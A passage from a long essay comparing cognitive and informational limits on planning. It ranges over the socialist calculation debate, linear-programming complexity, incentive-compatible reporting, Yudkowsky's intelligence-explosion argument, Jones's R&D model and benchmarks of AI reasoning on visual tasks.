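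People who can intervene later may not need a long-range prediction. Charles's mother became concerned after his bad term and told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. A city that covers overdue rent when a family falls behind doesn't have to know six years earlier which families will need it. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether predictions lead to better outcomes. Improving outcomes requires knowing what helps as well as who is at risk. A city could find out what helps by offering rent money to some families and legal advice to others and comparing the results. The prediction contests did not test how much the choice between these kinds of help would improve with better thinking.

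## Planning a national economy

Planning a whole economy requires getting honest figures from every factory and turning them into a plan. Factory managers often have a good reason to mislead the planning ministry, because it uses their figures to set their factories' targets. Economists have argued for about a century over which of these two tasks makes central planning fail, in what they call the socialist calculation debate.

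Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 by arguing that if the state owned every mine and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices, and planners couldn't tell whether a new railway was worth the steel it would use. Lionel Robbins added in 1934 that planners without a market would have to solve millions of equations. The best-known socialist answer came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange in 1936. As *Planned Economies* summarizes it, Lange's planning board would simulate a market by proposing prices, asking firms what they would buy and produce at those prices, and adjusting the prices until supply matched demand.

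### Facts that nobody has in one place

Friedrich Hayek changed the argument in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He agreed that finding the best use of a country's resources would be a matter of logic if someone had all the relevant facts, but nobody does. People instead have what he called "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail empty or half-full. The ship would have left by the time a ministry had collected that fact. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) lists this problem of reaction time as part of Hayek's case, along with the problem that much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words.

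Hayek argued that markets work without anyone collecting these facts. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. None of them needs to know about the mine, and nobody needs a list of what each could use instead.

Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He now answered Hayek and Robbins by proposing to put the equations on a computer, which he said would solve them in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

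Robbins's objection was about a cognitive limit, which a fast computer overcomes. Hayek's objection remains, because somebody still has to find the numbers that go into the equations. He saw the limit as environmental, since even a planner who could calculate instantly would not know that a particular steamer was half-empty.

### A plan for coats and blankets

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out in 1939 how to calculate the best plan for a factory, using a method that mathematicians now call linear programming. It assumes that everything grows in proportion, so that twice as many coats need twice as much cloth and are worth twice as much. Here is a small example:

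| | One coat | One blanket | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth (meters) | 2 | 3 | 120 |
| Labor (hours) | 4 | 1 | 140 |
| Value to the planner | 5 | 4 | |

If the factory makes *c* coats and *b* blankets, the planner wants to maximize 5*c* + 4*b* while keeping 2*c* + 3*b* at or below 120 and 4*c* + *b* at or below 140. On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area, and at least one best plan always lies at a corner. The corners here are making nothing, making 40 blankets (worth 160), making 35 coats (worth 175), and making 30 coats and 20 blankets (worth 230), which is the best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner as long as the value keeps rising.

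The solution also gives a price for each input, which economists call a shadow price. One more meter of cloth would raise the best total by 1.1, and one more hour of labor would raise it by 0.7. If someone proposes a scarf that takes one meter and one hour, its inputs are worth 1.8, so the factory should make it only if the planner values it at more than that. A manager can use the two prices to decide this without seeing the plan, much as Hayek's manufacturers can respond to the price of tin without knowing about the mine.

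### A thousand years for one plan

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), first assumes that the planners have all the data and considers how long the calculation would take. The fastest methods he knew of were guaranteed to finish in a number of steps proportional to (*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε), where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^3.5.

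A good program on a desktop computer could then handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, but Shalizi generously assumed one second. The economist Alec Nove had counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983, so a plan that ignored location would take about a second to compute. Such a plan would leave out transport, and a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion variables. The computation would take 1000^3.5, or about 3 × 10¹⁰, times as long, which is roughly a thousand years. If places and dates together multiplied the number of variables by a million, it would take 10²¹ times as long.

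Shalizi considered several ways to shorten the computation. Accepting a rougher answer saves little, because the computing time depends on the logarithm of the error. Allowing an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the time. Planners could also publish shadow prices and let firms make their own decisions, but as far as anyone knew, those prices take as long to compute as the plan. The economist John Quiggin, commenting on Crooked Timber's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), agreed that computing the prices and computing the plan are versions of the same problem.

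Splitting the economy into a thousand separate plans would save a great deal of time, since at one second each they would take 17 minutes in total. However, the plans would all draw on the same workers, and none would account for what the others required. Shalizi observed that each part would then resemble a firm, and the mismatches between the parts would resemble what socialists call the anarchy of the market.

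The figure of a thousand years depended on the methods known in 2012, so it was not a fixed property of the economy. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose guaranteed running time grows roughly as *n*^2.37. With it, a plan a thousand times larger would take about 13 million times as long, or five months instead of one second. The method relies on ways of multiplying large tables of numbers that are too cumbersome for practical use. Ordinary software, however, often runs much faster than its guarantees. *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, 2026) describes the simplex method as much faster than theory can explain.

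### Balancing a plan with few links

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) defended planning in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, arguing that advances in computing had changed the debate. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist in Glasgow, estimated that computers had become about 100 billion times faster than hand calculation. He suggested that a program might balance production far faster than a market could. The pair's reply to the problem of size is that an economy's table of inputs is sparse. A coat needs cloth, buttons, thread and labor, but it doesn't directly need most of the other 12 million products.

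Suppose each tonne of steel takes 0.6 tonnes of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. The country wants 100 tonnes of steel for final use. That requires 60 tonnes of coal, which requires 6 more tonnes of steel, which requires 3.6 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 106.4 tonnes of steel and 63.8 of coal. A computer can follow the same steps for a whole economy. With 12 billion products and 100 direct inputs for each, one round takes 1.2 trillion multiplications. If every round halves the remaining error, 20 rounds reduce it to about a millionth. A computer that does a billion multiplications per second would finish in under seven hours. *Perron-Frobenius Theory in Nearly Linear Time* (2018) provides a method for solving equations of this type in time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the data.

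The table compares how fast each method's running time grows, assuming each takes one second for the smaller plan. The third row comes from Rob Axtell's work, which Shalizi cites, on people trading in pairs until nobody gains from further trade.

| Method | Time grows as | Time for a plan 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, guarantee from 2012 | *n*^3.5 | 1,000 years |
| Best plan, guarantee from 2019 | *n*^2.37 | 5 months |
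| Trade in pairs | *n*² | 12 days |
| Balancing a sparse plan | *n* | 17 minutes |

The last two methods are faster partly because they do less. The outcome of pairwise trade depends on who happens to meet whom. Planners can use balancing to calculate how much coal and steel they need for a list of final goods they have already chosen, if they know one way of making each product. They can't use it to decide whether to make coats or blankets, or which of two steelmaking processes to use. Defenders of planning can fairly answer that no real market finds the best allocation either, so planners need only match what markets achieve. If the defenders are right, computing time is probably not the main obstacle.

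### What the algorithm of 2026 settled

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, found by AI. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, researchers had long known how to solve linear programs in weakly polynomial time, meaning the number of steps may grow with the number of digits in the data. More digits make each multiplication slower, and with these methods they also increase the number of multiplications.

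Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others can need up to about five divisions for each digit of the smaller number, even though it always starts with just two numbers. By contrast, adding a hundred numbers takes 99 additions whether they have three digits or thirty. We now know that linear programming also has a method whose number of steps is limited by a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the numbers have. This was previously an open question.

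This settles an important theoretical question but does little for a planning ministry. Few factory managers know their plant's capacity to more than three or four digits, so long numbers were not what made national planning slow. "Strongly polynomial" also doesn't mean fast. Growth of *n*¹⁰ in the number of steps would qualify, and with 12 billion variables that would mean more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Like any other method, the algorithm takes the table of cloth, labor and values as given, so if the table is wrong, the plan it finds may not be the best one for the real factory.

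OpenAI released a second result on the same day, which Kalai had tried to obtain in 2010 with a large online collaboration (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). It shows that for some problems, even the shortest path along the edges between two corners can be longer than any fixed power of the problem's size. So no version of the simplex method that only moves from corner to corner can be fast in every case. But Huiberts reports that the smallest example has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, so no planner will ever encounter one, and the programs people use don't follow the edges exactly.

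Real economies also don't always fit the assumption that inputs and outputs grow in proportion. Shalizi's example is a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and fuel even if it is nearly empty. Suppose somebody in the coat factory must spend 60 hours setting up a loom before the factory can make any blankets. The best plan without the loom is still 35 coats, worth 175. The best plan with the loom is 12 coats and 32 blankets, worth 188. A plan halfway between them, with 23.5 coats and 16 blankets, is impossible because it would take 170 hours. Mathematicians call such a problem nonconvex.

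The planner can still solve the problem twice, with the loom and without it. Fifty such choices would allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. Many useful cases are easier, as with the traveling salesman problem, and airlines schedule thousands of flights despite fixed costs. Fixed costs cause trouble for markets too. As Shalizi points out, they lead to monopolies, and the theorems on the efficiency of competitive markets no longer apply.

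### Why managers misreport

Shalizi thought there was no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners about what they have and can do. Suppose the manager of the coat factory reports 120 hours of labor instead of 140. The best plan for the reported figures is 24 coats and 24 blankets, worth 216 instead of 230. The manager gets an easy target, and the country loses output worth 14. The planner calculated correctly, so a faster computer would not recover the loss. Honest mistakes also cause trouble. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) mentions a Soviet researcher who complained of spending 90% of the time cleaning data and only 10% modeling.

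Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, so a manager who revealed spare capacity could expect a harder job the next year. Targets also distorted what factories made. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) gives the example of a factory judged by the number of items it makes, which does better with ten million defective products than with slightly fewer excellent ones. The reviewer nevertheless thought the main problem was getting the right goods to the right factories.

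Shalizi's claim is too strong, because a planner can sometimes choose a rule under which factories do best by reporting their true values. Suppose two factories want the same machine, which is worth 8 to the first and 6 to the second. Each reports a value in a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the machine but pays the lower bid. If both bid honestly, the first factory wins and pays 6. It would still pay 6 if it exaggerated, and if it bid less than 6 it would lose the chance to buy a machine worth 8 to it for 6. The second could win only by bidding more than 8, and would then pay 8 for a machine worth 6 to it. William Vickrey published this analysis in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to more complicated decisions.

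So what looks like an environmental limit on honest data is partly a limit on how well planners design their rules. But the solution works only if the two factories don't collude and they care about the money they pay, which a manager may not do if the state covers all losses. They also need to know what the machine is worth to them. This is a reasonable assumption with a few machines, but a factory would struggle to value every combination of thousands of inputs it might receive.

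### Choosing weights and testing new products

The values of 5 and 4 in the coat example were arbitrary. If the planner valued blankets at 8 instead of 4, the best plan would be 40 blankets and no coats. A planner who spent one second choosing a value for each of 12 billion combinations of product and place would need 380 years. Kantorovich avoided assigning values by having planners fix the proportions in advance, for example three coats for every two blankets, and then maximize the number of sets, but somebody still has to choose the proportions.

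Shalizi argues that voting doesn't remove the difficulty, because citizens could debate only a summary of the plan. Officials would have to fill in the details, and each detail involves the same kind of judgment about what matters. Markets also weight people's wants, in proportion to the money each person can spend. Shalizi finds this weighting ugly because it puts the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor. A more equal distribution of income would change it without a central plan.

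Cockshott and Cottrell's 1993 book *Towards a New Socialism* has a partial answer. They would let people buy consumer goods at prices that balance supply and demand. If coats sold for much more than the value of the labor that went into them, planners would make more coats. Planners could then learn the weights from what people choose, but only by keeping a market for consumer goods.

Shops can't give planners information about products that nobody has made. Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture that competition is a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown. Before anyone sells a new kind of coat, buyers may not know whether they would want it, and an engineer may not know what it will cost to produce. A survey can't collect these facts because they don't exist until someone makes the coat and tries to sell it.

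A planner could run trials too, so this doesn't by itself show that markets are better. The more important difference may be who decides what to try. A single planner will skip ideas it considers hopeless, as the AI model nearly did with the seven-round AES cipher. In a market, an entrepreneur with an unusual belief needs only a few willing investors. Most such ventures lose money, so having many independent decision-makers is an expensive way to find the ones that succeed. But to get the same results, a planner would have to fund some trials it expected to fail.

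A recent simulation shows how much results depend on whether a model includes these problems. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a computerized planner with a simulated market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's average welfare loss was about 0.10 in the ten main test economies, compared with 0.31 for the market, and the planner also did better in every other test. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favors the planner. Only the planner uses the table of inputs, and in a typical run about 41% of the sectors have no firm in the market version. Innovation appears only as a penalty, so neither side can invent anything. Lying to the planner brings no net gain, but only because the program sets penalties that outweigh the gains from the one kind of exaggeration it tests.

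### Whether AI changes Hayek's argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that very capable AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn tacit local knowledge into data that others can use, and it lets a central office process far more data. The first eases an environmental limit by giving the planner facts it couldn't get before, and the second eases a cognitive limit.

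Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in their slides for the same work, present a model with a headquarters and a local entrepreneur, who could be a café manager who knows the customers. The manager and headquarters each decide how much effort to put into the business, then bargain over the profit. Each puts in more effort if they could also do well without the other. If the manager can't pass on what they know, the café building is useless to headquarters without the manager. Owning the building then gives headquarters no extra bargaining power, but it would give the manager some, so the business does better if the manager owns it.

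If AI can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own both the building and the knowledge. Who should own them then depends on whose effort matters more. In a second part of the model, headquarters can handle the knowledge of only a limited number of cafés, and control moves to the center as AI raises that limit. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson cite growing concentration in retail, finance and utilities as early evidence. That evidence is weak, because concentration in American retail was rising decades before companies had capable AI.

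Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same model could support the opposite conclusion. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how widely people can use the best AI and on whose knowledge it learns first. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of ownership supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

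Those doubts seem justified. Herbert Simon, whom Shalizi quotes, imagined in 1991 a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, since most people work inside organizations that plan their activities. But firms buy and sell at prices that others help to set, and profit gives them something definite to maximize. A chain of ten thousand cafés run by AI would still learn the price of coffee from a market. Its success would show that AI makes larger firms workable, but not that AI could plan a whole economy, because that planner would have no outside prices to use.

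*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) raises a further problem for AI planners, which learn from records of past choices. Those records are informative because people had to give something up for what they chose. If an AI replaced the market, people would no longer face the same trade-offs, so the old records would become a poorer guide to what they want. According to the paper, a way of getting people to reveal their preferences without having to give anything up would refute this argument. Today's AI models can ask millions of people detailed questions, which might reveal a good deal about what they would buy. But people still have little reason to answer carefully or honestly if their answers decide how much they get.

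### Prices collect facts and do arithmetic

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes a long tradition in economics that sees markets as doing calculations too large for any central body. On this view, prices help with a cognitive limit. Hayek saw prices mainly as a way to pass on knowledge, which helps with an environmental limit. A small example shows that prices do both at once.

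Suppose a board following Lange's 1936 scheme has to set the price of tin. At a price of 3, users ask for 120 tonnes and mines offer 60. At 5, users ask for 80 and mines offer 100. At 4.5, both amounts are 90, so the board keeps that price. It could have found 4.5 with one line of algebra if it had known from the start that users want 180 − 20*p* tonnes at price *p* and mines supply 20*p*, but nobody had those formulas. Each round gave the board some information about users and mines and was also a step in the calculation, so we can't say how much of its original difficulty came from missing information rather than unfinished calculation.

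*Crisis without Collapse* cites a theorem, developed by mathematical economists between 1974 and 1982, that no other system in a broad class can reach an efficient result while exchanging fewer numbers than a price system does. Users of tin only have to say how much they want at the current price, not describe every use they could make of it. The theorem assumes that there are no fixed costs and no side effects such as pollution, so it fails in many of the cases that also give planners trouble. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) also treats prices as a telecommunications system, and emphasizes the information that it loses. For example, a manufacturer can tell from a higher price that tin is scarce, but not whether the mine will reopen next month or never. A planner with the mine's repair schedule could give better advice about whether to redesign a product.

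The answers also depend on how the board uses them. If a large user claims to need 20 tonnes less at every price, the board will settle on a price of 4 instead of 4.5. If the user then receives only the amount it claimed to need, it will be short of tin, as it would be in a market. If it can get the rest some other way, the board's figures will soon be worthless.

Figures that people once gave honestly, or that officials took from ordinary records, can also become less accurate once a ministry relies on them. Suppose a ministry finds that last year's flour use predicts each bakery's needs very well, and starts to allocate flour accordingly. Bakeries then have a reason to use more flour this year than they need. A clever planner might foresee this and choose a better rule, but the old records contain little evidence of how much flour bakeries will waste to protect next year's supply, because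 they come from a time when using more brought no reward. The ministry may have to try the rule in one region to find out.

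## How returns to cognition differ across the cases

A ministry that tests its flour rule in one region has judged that it will learn more from an experiment than from further thought about the old records. Whether it is right depends on how much is left to gain from thinking, which varies widely among the seven cases.

| Case | First explanation of the limit | What moved it | What better thinking gained | What stays out of reach |
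|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing AI experiments | Slow, scarce processors | Better choices of what to test | Experts' scores in under half the processor time | Final tests that must run their full length |
| HAWK signatures | A hard fact of mathematics | A new idea | An attack on HAWK-512 about 4 trillion times cheaper | The remaining 2¹⁰⁸ steps |
| Bad loans in CDOs | Only the bank knew which loans were bad | Nothing yet for large pools, though a pooling rule could | Detection of crude traps | Subtle traps, if the hardness assumption holds |
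| Protein shapes | A calculation too long for any computer | Decades of data, then a better network | Median error of 0.96 ångströms instead of 2.8 | Proteins with few relatives or several shapes |
| Weather | Chaos, with a limit of about two weeks | Better models, computers and satellites | Part of the three days gained in thirty years | A given day's weather after about 15 days, probably |
| Children's lives | Nobody knew, and the contest was a test | Very little so far | Somewhat better predictions than a four-variable formula | Events that have not happened yet |
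| National economy | Robbins blamed the arithmetic, Hayek the missing facts | Faster algorithms, for the arithmetic | A guarantee of five months instead of 1,000 years for a huge plan | Facts that managers hide or nobody has discovered |

A plot of results against thinking would look very different in each case. In the two-door problem, results for a planner who replans after every sound jump when the planner looks three actions ahead, then level off. The computation needed to attack HAWK barely changed for two years and then dropped suddenly. Before the drop, more computing with the old methods would have gained an attacker almost nothing.

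A little thought improves predictions of children's lives, because it is enough to pick out a few obvious facts, but further thought hardly helps. Weather forecasts improve more gradually towards a plateau, which better instruments raise. More thought would hardly have improved predictions of protein structure in 1980, when there was little data to learn from, but by 2018 it improved them a lot. For a planned economy, the returns must be measured separately for the arithmetic and the plan, because better algorithms speed up the arithmetic enormously but may hardly improve the plan if the factories' figures are false.

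### A model with three inputs

Let *P*(*c*, *i*, *w*) be the quality of a result, where *c* is the amount of thinking, *i* is the information the planner has, and *w* is the rest of the world, including prices, rules and other people's actions. The better-planner test raises *c* and holds *i* and *w* fixed. The changed-world test holds *c* fixed and changes *i* or *w*. To compare domains, we can express the return to cognition as an elasticity:

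ε = (∂*P*/∂*c*) × (*c*/*P*)

The elasticity of a result with respect to thinking is roughly the percentage by which the result improves when thinking increases by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5 throughout, four times as much thinking doubles the result. If it is 0.1 throughout, four times as much thinking improves the result by only about 15%.

How much extra thinking helps usually depends on how much information the planner has. Suppose a quiz contestant chooses among four answers and has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. One question is a long piece of arithmetic. With enough thought, the contestant can get it right 90% of the time, but anyone who has seen the answer sheet gets it right without thinking. Another question asks which of four cards the host has in a pocket. Here, thinking helps only if the contestant has the answer sheet, which is written in a simple code that the contestant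 must work out.

| Question | Little thought, no sheet | More thought, no sheet | Little thought, with sheet | More thought, with sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 25% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden card | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

In the arithmetic case, thinking and information are substitutes, because thinking adds 65 percentage points without the sheet and nothing with it. In the card case, they are complements, because thinking adds nothing without the sheet and 75 percentage points with it.

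The card question also shows why people can keep arguing about the cause of a failure. The contestant needs both more thought and the sheet to improve by 75 points, so whichever we add second seems to produce the whole improvement. The limit looks environmental if we add the sheet second, and cognitive if we add the thought second. Nothing in the problem makes one order correct. Lindblom's official was in a similar position, because the wage agreements were useful only to someone who also thought of adding them up.

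The proposal is therefore to ask how *P* changes with *c* in a particular domain, given the information available there, instead of asking which kind of limit a planner faces. *P* can change a little, a lot, or not at all until *c* reaches some threshold. We can answer this question without dividing a joint effect between two causes.

### Thinking that produces more thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what happens when thinking produces a better thinker. An AI that improves its own design can use the improved version to look for further improvements, so the result of one round becomes the *c* of the next. Yudkowsky called the gain from this process the return on cognitive reinvestment.

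He illustrated it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to *k* new ones. With *k* below 1, a reaction dies out. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut the reactor down. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast an AI improves would likewise depend on how long each round of improvement takes, such as whether it can rewrite its software or has to wait for a new chip factory.

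Yudkowsky set out three positions on the size of *k* for AI. The most pessimistic position is that each further gain requires exponentially more work, so *w* units of work improve the AI by only log *w*. In base 10, 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 to the original work raises the improvement only to log 1,003, or 3.0013, and another round leaves the first four decimal places unchanged. The second position puts *k* slightly above 1, because the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades and any one AI would contribute only a small part of all research.

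The third position, which Yudkowsky defends, puts *k* well above 1. Part of his evidence is that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus* from earlier ancestors. He admits that this argument is very oversimplified. Evolution also works differently from research, so research may not follow the same curve. More usefully, he suggests that each side write down its curve and name the past observations that would refute it.

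Jaffe and Sherburn's test of how well models choose experiments provides one of the measurements needed to calculate *k*, since better choices speed up AI research. The calculation also requires knowing how much faster research as a whole becomes, and how much that research improves the next model's choices.

### Plans that reach years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that returns to cognition shrink as plans reach further into the future. Their example is weather forecasting. A detailed computer model easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day two months away, both do about as well as the seasonal average, and more skill doesn't help. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions nobody can answer, and to spend their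 effort on the ones in between.

Barak and Edelman think that companies and countries are unpredictable in much the same way. If so, an AI would have a large advantage as an engineer, because others can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but little advantage as a chief executive, because a company's strategy takes years to judge. They also insist that an AI that plans for the long term be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, because those are the people it would compete with.

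Their evidence includes scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak support, because in the same data chief executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85, as one would expect if ability helped. The scores also come from people, so they can't show what a planner far outside the human range could do.

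Critics have answered that a planner can steer toward a goal without foreseeing the distant future. Suppose a shop's forecast of demand is off by 1% today and the error doubles every month, so that the forecast is worthless after seven months. A manager who counts the stock and adjusts the orders each month still never works with an error above 2%. A better planner can gain by noticing changes sooner and responding well, without seeing further ahead. Chaos can even help a planner steer, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle.

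Small advantages can also compound. If two firms start equal and one earns 1% more each month and reinvests everything, it will be 3.3 times as large as its rival after ten years, without anyone having to predict the tenth year. A related reply is that the weather varies within a fixed range, whereas wealth and technology can keep growing, so the past average is a poor forecast for them. Barak responded that a simple rule can usually capture the predictable part of such trends.

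The replies seem right that limited foresight doesn't cap the returns to cognition in long projects. They are most convincing where results come back quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with a tax that a government can adjust every year, and less so for something like a dam, which can't be moved. Barak and Edelman's comparison still matters, because people with good AI tools could also steer and compound their gains. The advantage of a fully automated firm would then depend on how much its rivals lose by having people make the final decisions.

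### Planes, pilots and research budgets

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked what limits the usefulness of intelligence when it is abundant. He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" and the other resources that then become scarce. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little from having more of them once it has run out of planes.

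*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page about the essay, lists Amodei's five limiting factors. Experiments take time, some problems need new data, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits. The cases include examples of most of these, such as the six-month final test and the factory managers who understate their factories' capacity. Amodei expects the factors to hold back a very capable AI at first, but less as it finds ways around them. The main uncertainty is how quickly it would do so.

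Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into a formula. In his model, research consists of many tasks, machines do some of them, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget among all of them to make the fastest progress. The elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence then equals the share of the budget that goes to machines, so it can never exceed 1. If a laboratory spends 30% of its budget on machines and they become 1% more productive, it can get the same work from them while saving 0.3% of its total budget, which it can spend on making faster progress.

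It also falls as machines improve, because their tasks become cheap and most of the money goes to the tasks that still need people. How sharply it falls depends on how badly a slow task holds up the rest. For a moderate setting of that bottleneck (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), progress per dollar is proportional to 1/(γ/√*m* + 1 − γ)², where γ is the share of tasks that machines do and *m* is how much more they accomplish per dollar than a person would. This gives the following speeds, relative to a laboratory whose machines are no better value than people:

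| Machines' advantage per dollar | Machines do half the tasks | Machines do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 28 |
| Without limit | 4 | 100 |

With half of the tasks automated, the elasticity is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.09 once machines are 100 times better value. Even infinitely productive machines would make research only four times as fast. Automating more tasks raises that ceiling far more than improving the machines at the tasks they already do. However, the model takes γ as given, and better thinking can be used to automate tasks that used to need a person. The low elasticity therefore applies to an AI that keeps to its present tasks. Amodei expects intelligence to get around the bottlenecks, which amounts to expecting γ to rise.

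### What longer reasoning gains, by type of task

Researchers can fairly easily measure the returns to one kind of thinking in AI models by giving the same model the same question and letting it reason for longer. In the test of choosing experiments, Claude Opus 5.0 was more than twice as efficient at the highest reasoning setting as at the lowest. Longer reasoning usually helps much less on questions about pictures.

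*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so it concentrates on weak spots. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols. A model that misreads the picture may spend the extra time drawing correct conclusions from a wrong description.

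A harder test separates thinking from information. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 25 models about things that a picture or silent video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers also ran several models at different settings, with results like these:

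| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra, medium to maximum | Claude Opus 5.5, medium to extra high |
|---|---|---|
| What someone thinks or wants | 31% to 45% | 27% to 27% |
| Whether an action is possible | 41% to 56% | 54% to 56% |
| How the scene looks from another position | 30% to 44% | 46% to 40% |
| Whether something is within reach | 22% to 22% | 63% to 59% |
| What has changed, and with what effect | 40% to 47% | 47% to 59% |

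Averaged over all eleven question types, the extra reasoning added about nine percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and one for Claude Opus 5.5. There were fewer than 50 questions of each type on average, so a change of a few points in any one row could be chance, but the same instruction to think harder clearly helped GPT-6 Astra more.

Information made a larger difference. When Guo and colleagues raised the number of video frames from 10 to 500, GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on the video questions. They also let some models use software to crop, enlarge and re-examine the images. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31% to 51% with this software, but it also used about fifteen times as many reasoning tokens, so the gain reflects both more thinking and better access to the image. Across four combinations of model and software, missed clues fell from 154 to 110. Mistakes about depth hardly changed,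 from 102 to 101, because enlarging a flat image doesn't show how far away things are.

People answered nearly all the questions from the pictures, so the pictures must contain enough information. By the better-planner test, the models' limit is therefore cognitive. But longer reasoning barely reduces parts of that limit, and the models seem to need better perception. A single quantity *c* doesn't distinguish between the two.

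Models do well on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgment, and on its photographs of real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, even at a low reasoning setting. On questions about which objects lie within a given distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. On the simulated scenes, people did better than all the untrained models. The exact gaps are uncertain because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, but "visual tasks" is evidently too broad a domain to have one curve for returns to cognition.

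### Where the measure runs into trouble

Thought has no unit that works across planners, whether we count hours, processor time or tokens. In the test by Guo and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 10,400 tokens of reasoning per question and scored 41.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5 used about 1,500 and scored 44.6%. It would be odd to conclude that Gemini did seven times as much thinking. Results have no common unit either, since a rise in accuracy from 96% to 98% can be counted as 2% more right answers or half as many wrong ones.

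We can avoid part of the difficulty by comparing a single planner with itself, or by asking what else would have produced the same improvement. Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the errors in a weather forecast's starting state to a tenth would extend the forecast's useful range by up to five days. A new forecasting method that added five days would be worth at least as much as that reduction in error, and we could make this comparison without measuring the thought that went into the method.

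A curve measured over one range may also change shape outside it. Anyone who tested the two-door problem only with planners that look one and two actions ahead would conclude that planning is useless. HAWK's reviewers had two years of similar evidence. A team can also make the opposite error by extending a steep curve past the point where a fixed waiting time limits further gains.

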